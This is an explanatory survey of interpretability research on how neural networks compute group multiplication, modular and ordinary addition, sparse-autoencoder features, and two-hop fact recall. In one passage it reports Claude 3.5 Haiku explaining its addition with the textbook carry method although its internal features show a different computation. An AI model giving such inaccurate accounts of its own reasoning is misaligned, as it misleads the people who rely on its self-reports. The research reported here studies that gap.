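In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied several groups, most closely the 120 shuffles of five cards. Their network, which had one hidden layer, received two shuffles, a and b, and had to choose the shuffle ab that has the same effect as b followed by a. Each hidden neuron looked up a number for a and a number for b, added them, and applied ReLU to the sum. The last layer turned the neurons' outputs into a score for each of the 120 possible answers.

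They explained the network with representation theory, the branch of mathematics that studies groups by means of matrices. A matrix is a grid of numbers that describes a transformation, such as a rotation. Multiplying two matrices gives the effect of one transformation followed by the other. In this branch of mathematics, a "representation" assigns a matrix ρ(g) to every element g of the group, so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network:

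1. looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b);
2. multiplies them to get ρ(ab);
3. scores each candidate answer c by the trace, or diagonal sum, of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c.

If c is the right answer, the last product is the matrix that changes nothing, which has the largest possible trace.

The evidence looked strong, because two representations together accounted for almost all of the network's lookup tables and 84.8% of the variation in its output scores. The sign representation assigns +1 to shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The standard representation uses 4 by 4 matrices.

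Ablations also supported the account. The network's loss, a measure of error, was about 0.000002, compared with about 4.8 for guessing. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched ρ(ab) in the standard representation raised the loss to 7.55. Removing the parts that matched only ρ(a) or ρ(b) made no difference. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the neurons' activity with the exact entries of ρ(ab), the loss fell by 70%.

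### The same networks, explained by cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) recreated this setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, training 128 networks on shuffles of five cards, but reached a different conclusion. They found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, except in the trivial case of +1 and −1. Instead, almost every neuron gave the same value to all the shuffles in a given family.

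These families are cosets. The shuffles that leave the card in slot 5 in place form a subgroup, since doing any two of them in a row gives another. Following each of them with the same extra shuffle produces a coset, such as all the shuffles that move the card from slot 5 to slot 2.

One of their examples shows how a neuron can use cosets. Suppose b moves the card in slot 5 to slot i, and a moves the card in slot j to slot 1. The combined shuffle moves the card from slot 5 to slot 1 exactly when i = j. The neuron receives these numbers:

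| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a, for each value of j | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| From b, for each value of i | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum is zero exactly when i and j match. Because ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, the network needs a second neuron with all the signs reversed. If either neuron is active, the card from slot 5 did not go to slot 1, and the network can rule out every answer that sends it there. The 25 combinations of starting and final slot are enough to identify any of the 120 shuffles.

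This account predicts much the same output scores as the matrices do. For the standard representation, the trace in step 3 equals the number of cards that ab and c put in the same slot, minus one. A network that counts matching cards therefore gives the same ranking as one that multiplies matrices, so researchers cannot distinguish the two by how well they fit the output scores.

Stander and colleagues supported their account with their own ablations. When they removed the neurons that did not follow cosets, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 networks and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two. They also designed interventions to test particular properties of the circuit, such as its reliance on sums that cancel to zero, and the results matched their predictions.

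### Combining the two accounts

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues did not say how ReLU neurons multiply matrices in general. The explanation by Stander and colleagues allowed many possible values for the weights, including some that would make the network perform badly.

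The missing structure is a set of points that the matrices rearrange. With four cards, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and every shuffle corresponds to a rotation or reflection that maps corners to corners. With five cards and the standard representation, the points are five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space.

Each neuron corresponds to an ordered pair of these points. That pair and one vector shared by every neuron in the circuit determine all of the neuron's input and output weights. The value a neuron takes from a shuffle depends on where the shuffle sends a point, so all shuffles that send the point to the same place give the same value, which produces the coset pattern. The neurons also match a representation because the matrices move the points.

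The group of five-card shuffles has two representations made of 4 by 4 matrices, and Chughtai and colleagues could not explain why networks learned the standard one much more often. The unified account explains the difference by the number of neurons each representation needs. Wu and colleagues showed that the standard representation needs at least five points and the other at least ten. A full circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair of points, so the standard representation needs at least 25 neurons and the other at least 100.

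### Testing an explanation with a proof

Wu and colleagues wanted a test that would expose an incomplete explanation, so they used compact proofs, a method Gross and colleagues had introduced the same year. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is wrong, so a poor explanation leads to a weak guarantee.

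For the shuffling networks, a program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates the margin by which the correct answer beats the best wrong answer in it. It then calculates the most that differences between the real and idealised networks' scores could reduce this margin. If the correct answer leads by 10 points and the differences could remove at most 6, the real network must also be right. If they could remove 12, the program cannot guarantee a correct answer for that input. The final bound is the share of inputs with a guarantee.

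Because of the symmetry the explanation describes, the idealised network has the same margin for all 14,400 pairs of shuffles, so the program needs to calculate it only once. The complete check took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the real network on every pair.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on five-card shuffles. All were about 100% accurate when tested on every input.

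| Basis for the guarantee | Result over 100 networks |
|---|---|
| Trying every input | Average bound of 100% |
| Coset account | Bound of 0% for every network |
| Unified account | Bound of at least 95% for 45 networks; average 50.4% |

Wu and colleagues inspected the weights and found that 45 of the 100 networks did not fit the unified account. In some, the neurons did not share the common vector, and in others some of the pairs of points were missing. The average bound was 91.7% for the 55 networks that did fit and 50.4% for all 100, so the bounds for the other 45 were close to zero. Yet all 100 networks showed both patterns the earlier researchers had reported, so without the proofs, Wu and colleagues might not have noticed that they understood only about half of the networks.

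A bound of zero is weaker evidence against an explanation than a high bound is in its favour, because the bound also depends on how someone turns the informal account into a program. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their program for the coset account may have relied on needlessly pessimistic assumptions. The coset account still contains true statements about the neurons, but in the form they tried, it does not specify enough of the network to support a guarantee.

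### Interventions that a different algorithm also passes

After the proofs, it was unclear why the coset account had done so well in causal tests. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks that cannot use cosets. They trained 128 networks to add numbers modulo 53, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 53. Because 53 is prime, the group of remainders has no subgroups except the whole group and zero alone, so there are no useful cosets for a neuron to follow.

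The table compares their accuracy figures with those of Stander and colleagues for five-card shuffles.

| Change to the network | Five-card shuffles | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the lookup tables for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs for one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Add noise with an average of +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
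| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every intervention affected both kinds of network in a similar way, though by different amounts. For example, Stander and colleagues expected exchanging the lookup tables to fail because the two inputs use different kinds of coset, but it also fails for addition, which has no such cosets and does not depend on the order of the inputs.

The most surprising result in the original tests came from replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which turns −3 into 3 instead of 0. This reduced the loss from about 2 in a million to less than 1 in a trillion. Stander and colleagues regarded this as a strange property that the matrix account did not predict. In the addition networks the loss also fell, from 0.0711 to 0.0045. Wu and colleagues explained this without cosets. ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|, and in their circuit the contributions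 from the x terms cancel out across the neurons. Switching to |x| roughly doubles the contributions from the |x| terms, which makes a network that is already right more confident.

In Othello-GPT, the edits changed colour and ownership at the same time. The coset account, by contrast, made specific predictions, but they followed from features that many algorithms share. A failed intervention would therefore have been strong evidence against the account, while a successful one was much weaker evidence for it.

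### The clock and the pizza

Networks trained on modular addition have a similar history. Earlier in 2023, Nanda, Chan and others studied a network that adds modulo 113. The algorithm they described later became known as the "clock". Chughtai and colleagues showed that it is a special case of their matrix account in which the matrices are rotations.

An ordinary clock face shows how it works for addition modulo 12. The network turns a number a into the angle of an hour hand and stores the angle's cosine and sine. To add b, it multiplies the stored values so as to rotate the hand further:

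cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b)

The network scores each candidate c by cos(a + b − c), where each letter stands for the corresponding angle. The score is largest when c points in the same direction as a + b. For example, 9 plus 5 gives 2, the remainder when 14 is divided by 12.

In 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues described an alternative they named the "pizza", which adds the positions of the two hands instead of rotating one by the other. Adding the positions for 3 o'clock and 5 o'clock gives a point in the direction of 4 o'clock. Doubling that angle gives 8, the correct sum.

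The method has trouble when the hands point in nearly opposite directions. The midpoint between 1 o'clock and 7 o'clock is the centre of the clock, which has no direction at all. In the version that Wu and colleagues set out, the score for a candidate is proportional to:

|cos((a − b)/2)| × cos(a + b − c)

The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor shrinks to zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. Networks compensate by using several circles whose hands turn at different speeds. If each unit moves the hand by two hours instead of one, the opposite inputs 1 and 7 land on the same point.

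The clock and pizza algorithms both place numbers on circles, and both usually give the right answer. Finding the circles in a network's activations, or showing that accuracy drops sharply without them, therefore supports both. Researchers can tell the two apart by changing the difference between a and b while keeping the sum the same. The clock's scores should not change, but the pizza's should fall as the inputs move apart on the circle.

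One of the ablations by Chughtai and colleagues may show a trace of this difference. When they kept only the components that their account predicts, the average loss fell for five-card shuffles but rose from about 0.00002 to 0.007 for addition modulo 113. The loss was still very small, so the account appeared to pass the test, but one would expect an increase if the scores also depended on the difference between the inputs.

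## 2023–2025: sparse dictionaries of a model's features

The researchers who studied Othello and card shuffles had to propose a network's categories before they could test them. From 2023, others hoped to get the categories from the network itself. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on a language model's activations without labels, then examined the units it learned.

### Why one neuron responds to several things

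*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks trained on artificial data do this when the features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs.

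Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, along directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, with strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along each of the others. ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, so the network recovers the right answer. If the first two are both active with strength 1, their readings are only 0.5, because each lowers the other's by 0.5. The arrangement works as long as the features are rarely active together.

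A researcher who inspects such a network neuron by neuron will see mixtures of features. The researcher can use sparsity to try to separate them, by looking for a large set of directions such that a few of them add up to any given activation. This search doesn't need a list of human concepts, but it does assume that the network's features are separate directions and that few of them are active at once.

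### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of numbers f, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Training adjusts the matrices Wₑ and W_d and the constants bₑ and b_d. Each number in f belongs to one entry in the dictionary, and each entry has its own direction, a column of W_d. Training minimises this loss:

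loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the size of the numbers in f and is weighted by λ. Training usually keeps every direction at length 1, because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the numbers in f and lengthening the directions to compensate. A later variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest numbers for each activation. A transcoder has a similar design but predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, so its entries describe a step of the computation instead of a single state.

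The entries have no names at first. People read the passages that activate an entry most strongly and look for a common theme, or they ask a language model such as GPT-4o-mini to write a description. They can then test the description by checking whether a model can use it to predict which other passages activate the entry.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They concluded that the typical entry was interpretable. The training had not used the entries' effects on the model's output, so those effects provided a separate check. The researchers took no position on whether a model is really composed of features or features are only a convenient description. Even so, their employer Anthropic, which develops Claude, described the next main obstacle to interpreting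 large models as "engineering rather than science" when it announced the paper.

### Larger dictionaries split features

An early complication was that the units depended on the size of the dictionary. One entry in a small dictionary could become several in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, a small dictionary had one entry for base64, a way of writing computer files as text, and a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text (recounted in Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*).

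Splitting may mean that the larger dictionary captures distinctions the smaller one missed, but it can also happen when the network makes no such distinctions. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six entries uses two of them, "blue" and "square", to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each combination, so it uses only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine combinations, even though the network has six units.

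### Why the penalty rewards absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a more misleading kind of splitting. In a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, one entry seemed to detect words that start with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short", which had its own entry.

For example, suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction s and the word "short" by a perpendicular direction t, both of length 1. The activation for "short" is s + t, and the activation for any other S word is s. One dictionary has s and t. Another has s and (s + t)/√2, a blend of s and t that also has length 1. The table gives the penalty for 100 words, before multiplying by λ.

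| Word | Number of words | Penalty per word, separate entries | Penalty per word, blended entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| "short" | 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Other S words | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| All other words | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for 100 words | 100 | 30 | 27.1 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every activation perfectly, but training favors the second because it uses fewer active entries on "short". In the second dictionary, the entry for "short" has absorbed the S direction, so the S entry is off for that word. The encoder computes the S entry as s − t, which is 1 for other S words and 1 − 1 = 0 for "short".

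Chanin and colleagues proved a similar result for a version without the length limit, in which the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases. They also trained an autoencoder on artificial activations made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, it recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, absorption appeared in that pair but did not affect the other two.

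In Gemma, the entry for "short" was only about a fifth as aligned with the S direction as the main S entry. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Ablating it sharply reduced the model's preference for S when asked for the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the entry's S component, ablating it had no significant effect.

The exception for "short" therefore comes from the dictionary. The model can name the word's first letter, and a linear probe trained on the same activations classifies the word correctly. Someone who relied on the S entry would wrongly conclude that the model treats "short" differently from other S words.

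Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma and their own for two other models. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure counts only cases where the main entry is inactive and a single other entry dominates, so it probably misses milder cases.

### Different sizes and seeds give different units

Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary could be canonical, meaning that its units are unique, complete and impossible to divide further. They compared eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, and two dictionaries for Gemma. For each entry in a larger dictionary, they looked for the direction in a smaller one with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

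Of the 1,536 entries in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 entries in the smallest. One of these 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". On text where that entry was active, the smallest dictionary's reconstruction error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger dictionary's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. The smallest dictionary therefore lacked some information altogether, rather than representing it more coarsely.

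Researchers tested whether dictionary entries could be divided by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries. The second autoencoder represented each direction with about four of its own 2,304 units. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into units for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of an entry's units, GPT-4o-mini picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

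The parts explained only 55% of the variation in the larger dictionary's directions. Like the first autoencoder, the second favours sparse descriptions, and its units are not necessarily the ones the model uses either. The experiment shows that many entries can be divided into parts people recognise, but it does not show that the model builds its representation of Einstein from those parts.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders of the same size that differed only in the random seed, which sets the weights before training. They paired the entries of two dictionaries to maximize the average similarity. An entry counted as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder weights or decoder weights, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

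By this standard, two dictionaries of about 32,000 entries for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their entries, and dictionaries of 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine Pythia dictionaries trained from different seeds, about 35% of one dictionary's entries appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched entries were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in another dictionary was almost unrelated to it.

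The overlap was higher for autoencoders with the sparsity penalty than for TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement. Longer training also increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. This last result counts most against the original hope that larger dictionaries would approach a complete list of the model's features.

Dictionaries trained from different seeds can share few entries and still agree at a coarser level. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the entries that reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. The entries that don't reappear mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns. Their individual directions differ between seeds, but they tend to lie in the same low-dimensional subspaces, so different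 dictionaries may be dividing the same subspace differently.

### Weekdays in a circle

A single direction cannot represent some structures. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped dictionary entries with similar directions and rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the activations rebuilt from one group formed a circle of the days of the week in calendar order, and other groups gave circles for months and for years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

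A circle gives day k the coordinates cos(2πk/7) and sin(2πk/7). If Monday is day 0, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78), so the first coordinate alone does not distinguish them. An autoencoder could use one entry for each coordinate, but two entries would then usually be active at once. The penalty discourages this, so the autoencoder tends to learn many entries that each cover part of the circle. Engels and colleagues had to recombine these entries to recover the whole circle.

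The researchers tested the model's circles of weekdays and months with questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. The researchers then moved the starting day to another point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation. GPT-2 had the circles too but answered only 8 weekday questions correctly, so a circle's presence doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

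In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to answer questions about months, whereas small networks trained on modular addition calculate with circles. Asked for the month six months after August, Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they patched the internal sum from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they patched the sum from a month question into an addition prompt, the model gave the expected number in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct, and never gave a month.

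Feucht and colleagues found no circle for the answer at the position and layer where Llama combines the two inputs. That circle appeared only several layers later. This is compatible with the earlier interventions, because the starting month's place on the circle determines which number the model adds, so moving the month changes the answer under either account. Edits to Othello-GPT similarly worked under both sets of labels.

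Engels and colleagues had also suggested that the weekday circle represents time continuously, because "very early on Monday" lay slightly closer to Sunday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B and found that adding a clock time moved a day's position on the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Steering a day halfway towards its neighbour changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same size along a separate early–late direction changed it by one to two hours.

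The activations also formed seven clusters in ordinary web text once Gupta and colleagues subtracted the effect of the preceding words. They conclude that the model has seven distinct states arranged in a circle. The idea of separate features was therefore partly right for weekdays, but a plain list leaves out their order. Days are already discrete, so the result may not apply to quantities that vary more smoothly.

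### Counting characters along a curve

Line length is closer to such a quantity. In fixed-width text, a model has to predict when the next word will no longer fit on the line. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They used a dictionary of 10 million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once.

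Ten features tracked the number of characters so far in the line. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. The average activations for the 150 possible counts lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. The ten features marked points along this curve, and two or three were active at a time, indicating a position between them.

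The model represents the count along a curve, which makes different counts easier to distinguish than a straight line would and uses far fewer dimensions than giving each count its own. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activation for one count with the average activation for another, the model changed where it put the line break. A linear probe also explained 98.5% of the variation in the count, so a researcher who had used only the probe might have concluded that the model stores the count along a straight line.

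The curve also makes the next step easier to describe. Another curve represents the width of the line, and certain attention heads rotate one curve so that it aligns with the other when the end of the line is near. Described with separate features, the same step becomes many interactions between pairs of features. Gurnee and colleagues call this fragmentation a "complexity tax".

Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tested four other ordered quantities in three models. They found similar curves when the model could work out the quantity from the current token, but more complicated or incoherent shapes when the quantity required information from several positions or from the meaning of the text. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, showed that a dictionary can represent a curved structure either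 with a small group of entries that together span it or with many that each cover one stretch. In the second case, a researcher who reads the entries one by one may not notice that they belong together.

### Using dictionaries for discovery

Defenders of the method reply that a dictionary can be useful without being canonical. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, and Paulo and Belrose describe the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition". A position paper cited in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) makes the same case in its title, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*.

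A probe often works better than a dictionary for finding a category that researchers can already label. Chanin and colleagues found that none of the dictionaries they tested had entries that identified first letters as well as a linear probe did. Dictionaries are more valuable when researchers do not know what to label. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to explain line breaking with only probes and patching, and made little progress. They later realised that they had trained probes for quantities other than the ones the model represents cleanly. The dictionary features led them to the right quantities, which they then confirmed with probes and interventions.

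This is good evidence that dictionaries are a useful source of hypotheses, and researchers also used them to trace how models add numbers. But it does not show that a dictionary is a complete inventory of a model's features. A concept missing from one dictionary may appear in another trained with a different seed, so its absence from one is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

In 2026, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled distinct features from several seeds to build more stable dictionaries without making reconstruction less accurate. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that good scores on standard tests do not show whether features are reproducible. In one of its comparisons on Gemma-2-2B, a dictionary trained on a tenth of the data scored 0.797 on a probing test, and one trained on all of it scored 0.805. Both used more than 1,200 active entries per activation,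 compared with about 40 in the dictionaries that Leask and colleagues studied, so the comparison is weaker evidence about very sparse dictionaries. By then, other researchers had begun to split a network's weights instead of its activations, partly to avoid feature splitting.

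## 2024–2025: steps that people expected in arithmetic, recall and physics

People often expect a model to follow a particular sequence of steps. To add 36 and 59 on paper, a pupil adds 6 and 9, writes 5, carries 1, and then adds 3, 5 and 1. To name the mother of a song's singer, most people would identify the singer first. To predict a planet's path, a physicist would calculate the gravitational force on it. Researchers looked for these steps in language models and in transformers trained on orbits, and found only some of them.

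### Addition by many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues traced how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Patching showed that the answer forms at the equals sign, in the MLP blocks of the middle and late layers. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough to produce correct answers.

Most of these neurons responded to a simple numerical pattern. One was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to an even first number, or to a number within a certain range. Many such neurons each add a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the top answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They defined a set of rule types, and a program matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons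 for each operation to at least one type.

The researchers then switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that the rule covers, and by less on other prompts. The drop was partial because each prompt depends on several types of rule. When they chose neurons from all the rules that apply to a given prompt, switching off 25 per layer brought accuracy close to zero. This held in another of the models, Pythia-6.9B, at every stage of training they tested, so the rules did not replace an earlier method.

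Nikankin and colleagues defined the rule types by looking at plots of neuron activity, and they acknowledge that the model's own abstractions may differ.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way models represent numbers. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In the activations, numbers varied along a line and also around circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted combination of nine quantities:

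a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

They propose that the models add by rotating around each circle separately, as in the "clock" account of modular addition. The table shows the angles for 36 + 59, leaving out full turns.

| Dial repeats every | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Angle for 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | 180° |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | 0° |
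| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | 180° |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 342° |

Neighbouring numbers are 3.6 degrees apart on the dial for 100, so a slightly inaccurate reading gives only the approximate size of the sum. On the dial for 10 they are 36 degrees apart, which makes the last digit much easier to read.

To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in the activation for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's score by 8.34. Patching in only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, while a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. The helix did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplication by 1.5, where it recovered 5.16 of a possible 7.86. A general-purpose summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions recovered more, so the models probably represent numbers in other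 ways too.

In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices that represent the two numbers to the last position, MLP blocks 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the operation that combines the two helices. Their evidence that the model represents numbers as helices is therefore stronger than their evidence that it adds them by rotation. In small networks, the "pizza" algorithm also represents numbers as circles but combines them differently.

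### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated its MLP blocks with 30 million transcoder features and mapped how the active ones influence each other. Two paths run in parallel:

1. **Size of the sum.** A feature for adding something near 57 leads to one for adding something near 36 to something near 60. This activates a feature for sums near 92.
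2. **Last digit.** Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to one for the combination 6 + 9, which works like an entry in a memorised table. This activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92. No feature in this account stores a carried 1. Someone who added the tens digits and forgot to carry would get 85, but the estimate of 92 already includes the contribution from 6 and 9. The estimate can be rough, because any value less than 5 away from the true sum gives the right answer.

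The table entry for 6 + 9 is needed because a simple unit cannot detect a particular sum in one step. Such a unit looks up one value for each input, adds the two values, and switches on if the total is positive. If it switches on for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, those two totals add up to a positive number. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four values, so at least one of these totals must also be positive. The unit therefore also switches on for a sum of 4 or 6, and cannot respond only to sums of 5.

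Claude uses the same table entry outside arithmetic prompts. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the 6 + 9 feature was active when the model had to predict the year, 1995. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the table entry is a reusable unit.

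When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Yet the features that led to its answer were the same as when it was given only the sum. Its reply was partly right, since the model does combine 6 and 9, but the carrying it described belongs to the textbook method. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process.

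This is one example, and the map heavily simplifies an approximation of the model. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Whether the three accounts conflict

Different models cannot explain all the differences between the findings, because the first two studies both included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Much of the difference arises because the studies describe the computation at different levels. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the input to each important GPT-J neuron as a sum of waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A neuron whose input rises and falls with a period of 10 can be active mainly for one last digit, which Nikankin and colleagues would record as a rule about last digits. The dials for 10 and 100 also resemble the two paths in Claude, one of which gives the last digit and the other the approximate size.

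Researchers still disagree about whether a single operation produces the sum. Nikankin and colleagues argue that it comes from many independent rules, and that wave-like features are only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue for a rotation, but allow that it may be one of several methods working together. The ablations don't settle this. Removing the helix from GPT-J's activations does about as much damage as removing the whole activation, but this would also happen if many separate rules used the helix as input.

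All three accounts explain much, but not all, of the models' behaviour without a carry step, so a carry signal could still exist in the unexplained part. In GPT-J, for example, the fitted waves gave about 75% of the performance of the real neuron inputs.

### Recalling two facts in a row

Researchers call a question such as "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" a two-hop question. The first hop goes from the song to Stevie Wonder, the intermediate answer, and the second goes from him to his mother, Lula. A model could skip the intermediate answer if it has learned to associate the song directly with Lula.

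In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested each hop in three sizes of LLaMA-2, using 45,595 prompts of 52 types. They applied the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers to see which words those activations made more likely. For the first hop, they checked whether Stevie Wonder's name scored higher when the prompt mentioned "Superstition" than when it mentioned "Thriller". For the second hop, they shifted the activation towards his name and checked whether the output moved closer to the model's answer to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

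| Test, at the best layer | Smallest model (7B) | Largest model (70B) | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the song raises the singer's score | 71% | 78% | 50% |
| Raising the singer's score moves the output the right way | 64% | 61% | 50% |

Both tests succeeded on the same prompt in up to 46% of cases for the smallest model, compared with 25% by chance. If the two results were unrelated, multiplying the tests' separate success rates (0.71 × 0.64) would give about the same figure, 45%. The average is therefore weak evidence that the hops work together, but the rate varied widely between types of question. For one type that asks for a country's national anthem, both tests succeeded in 66% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the version of the test.

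### When the second step comes too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (*Hopping Too Late*, 2024) tried to exclude shortcuts before looking for the two hops. One of their questions asks for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". They dropped it for any model that still answered "Yoko Ono" when the prompt left out either the song or the word "performer". The same test removed 10% to 14% of their 82,020 questions, depending on the model.

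They then patched activations into a separate prompt that gets the model to describe what each one represents. Activations from the end of phrases like "the performer of Imagine" revealed the intermediate answer, here John Lennon, in 41% to 78% of cases across six models. The method can miss information that is present, so the true rates may be higher.

Finding the intermediate answer did not guarantee a correct final answer. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate answer appeared in 46% of the cases the model got right and 46% of those it got wrong, although the model could recall both facts separately. On average, the intermediate answer first appeared at about layer 9 of 32 in the correct cases and about layer 12 in the incorrect ones.

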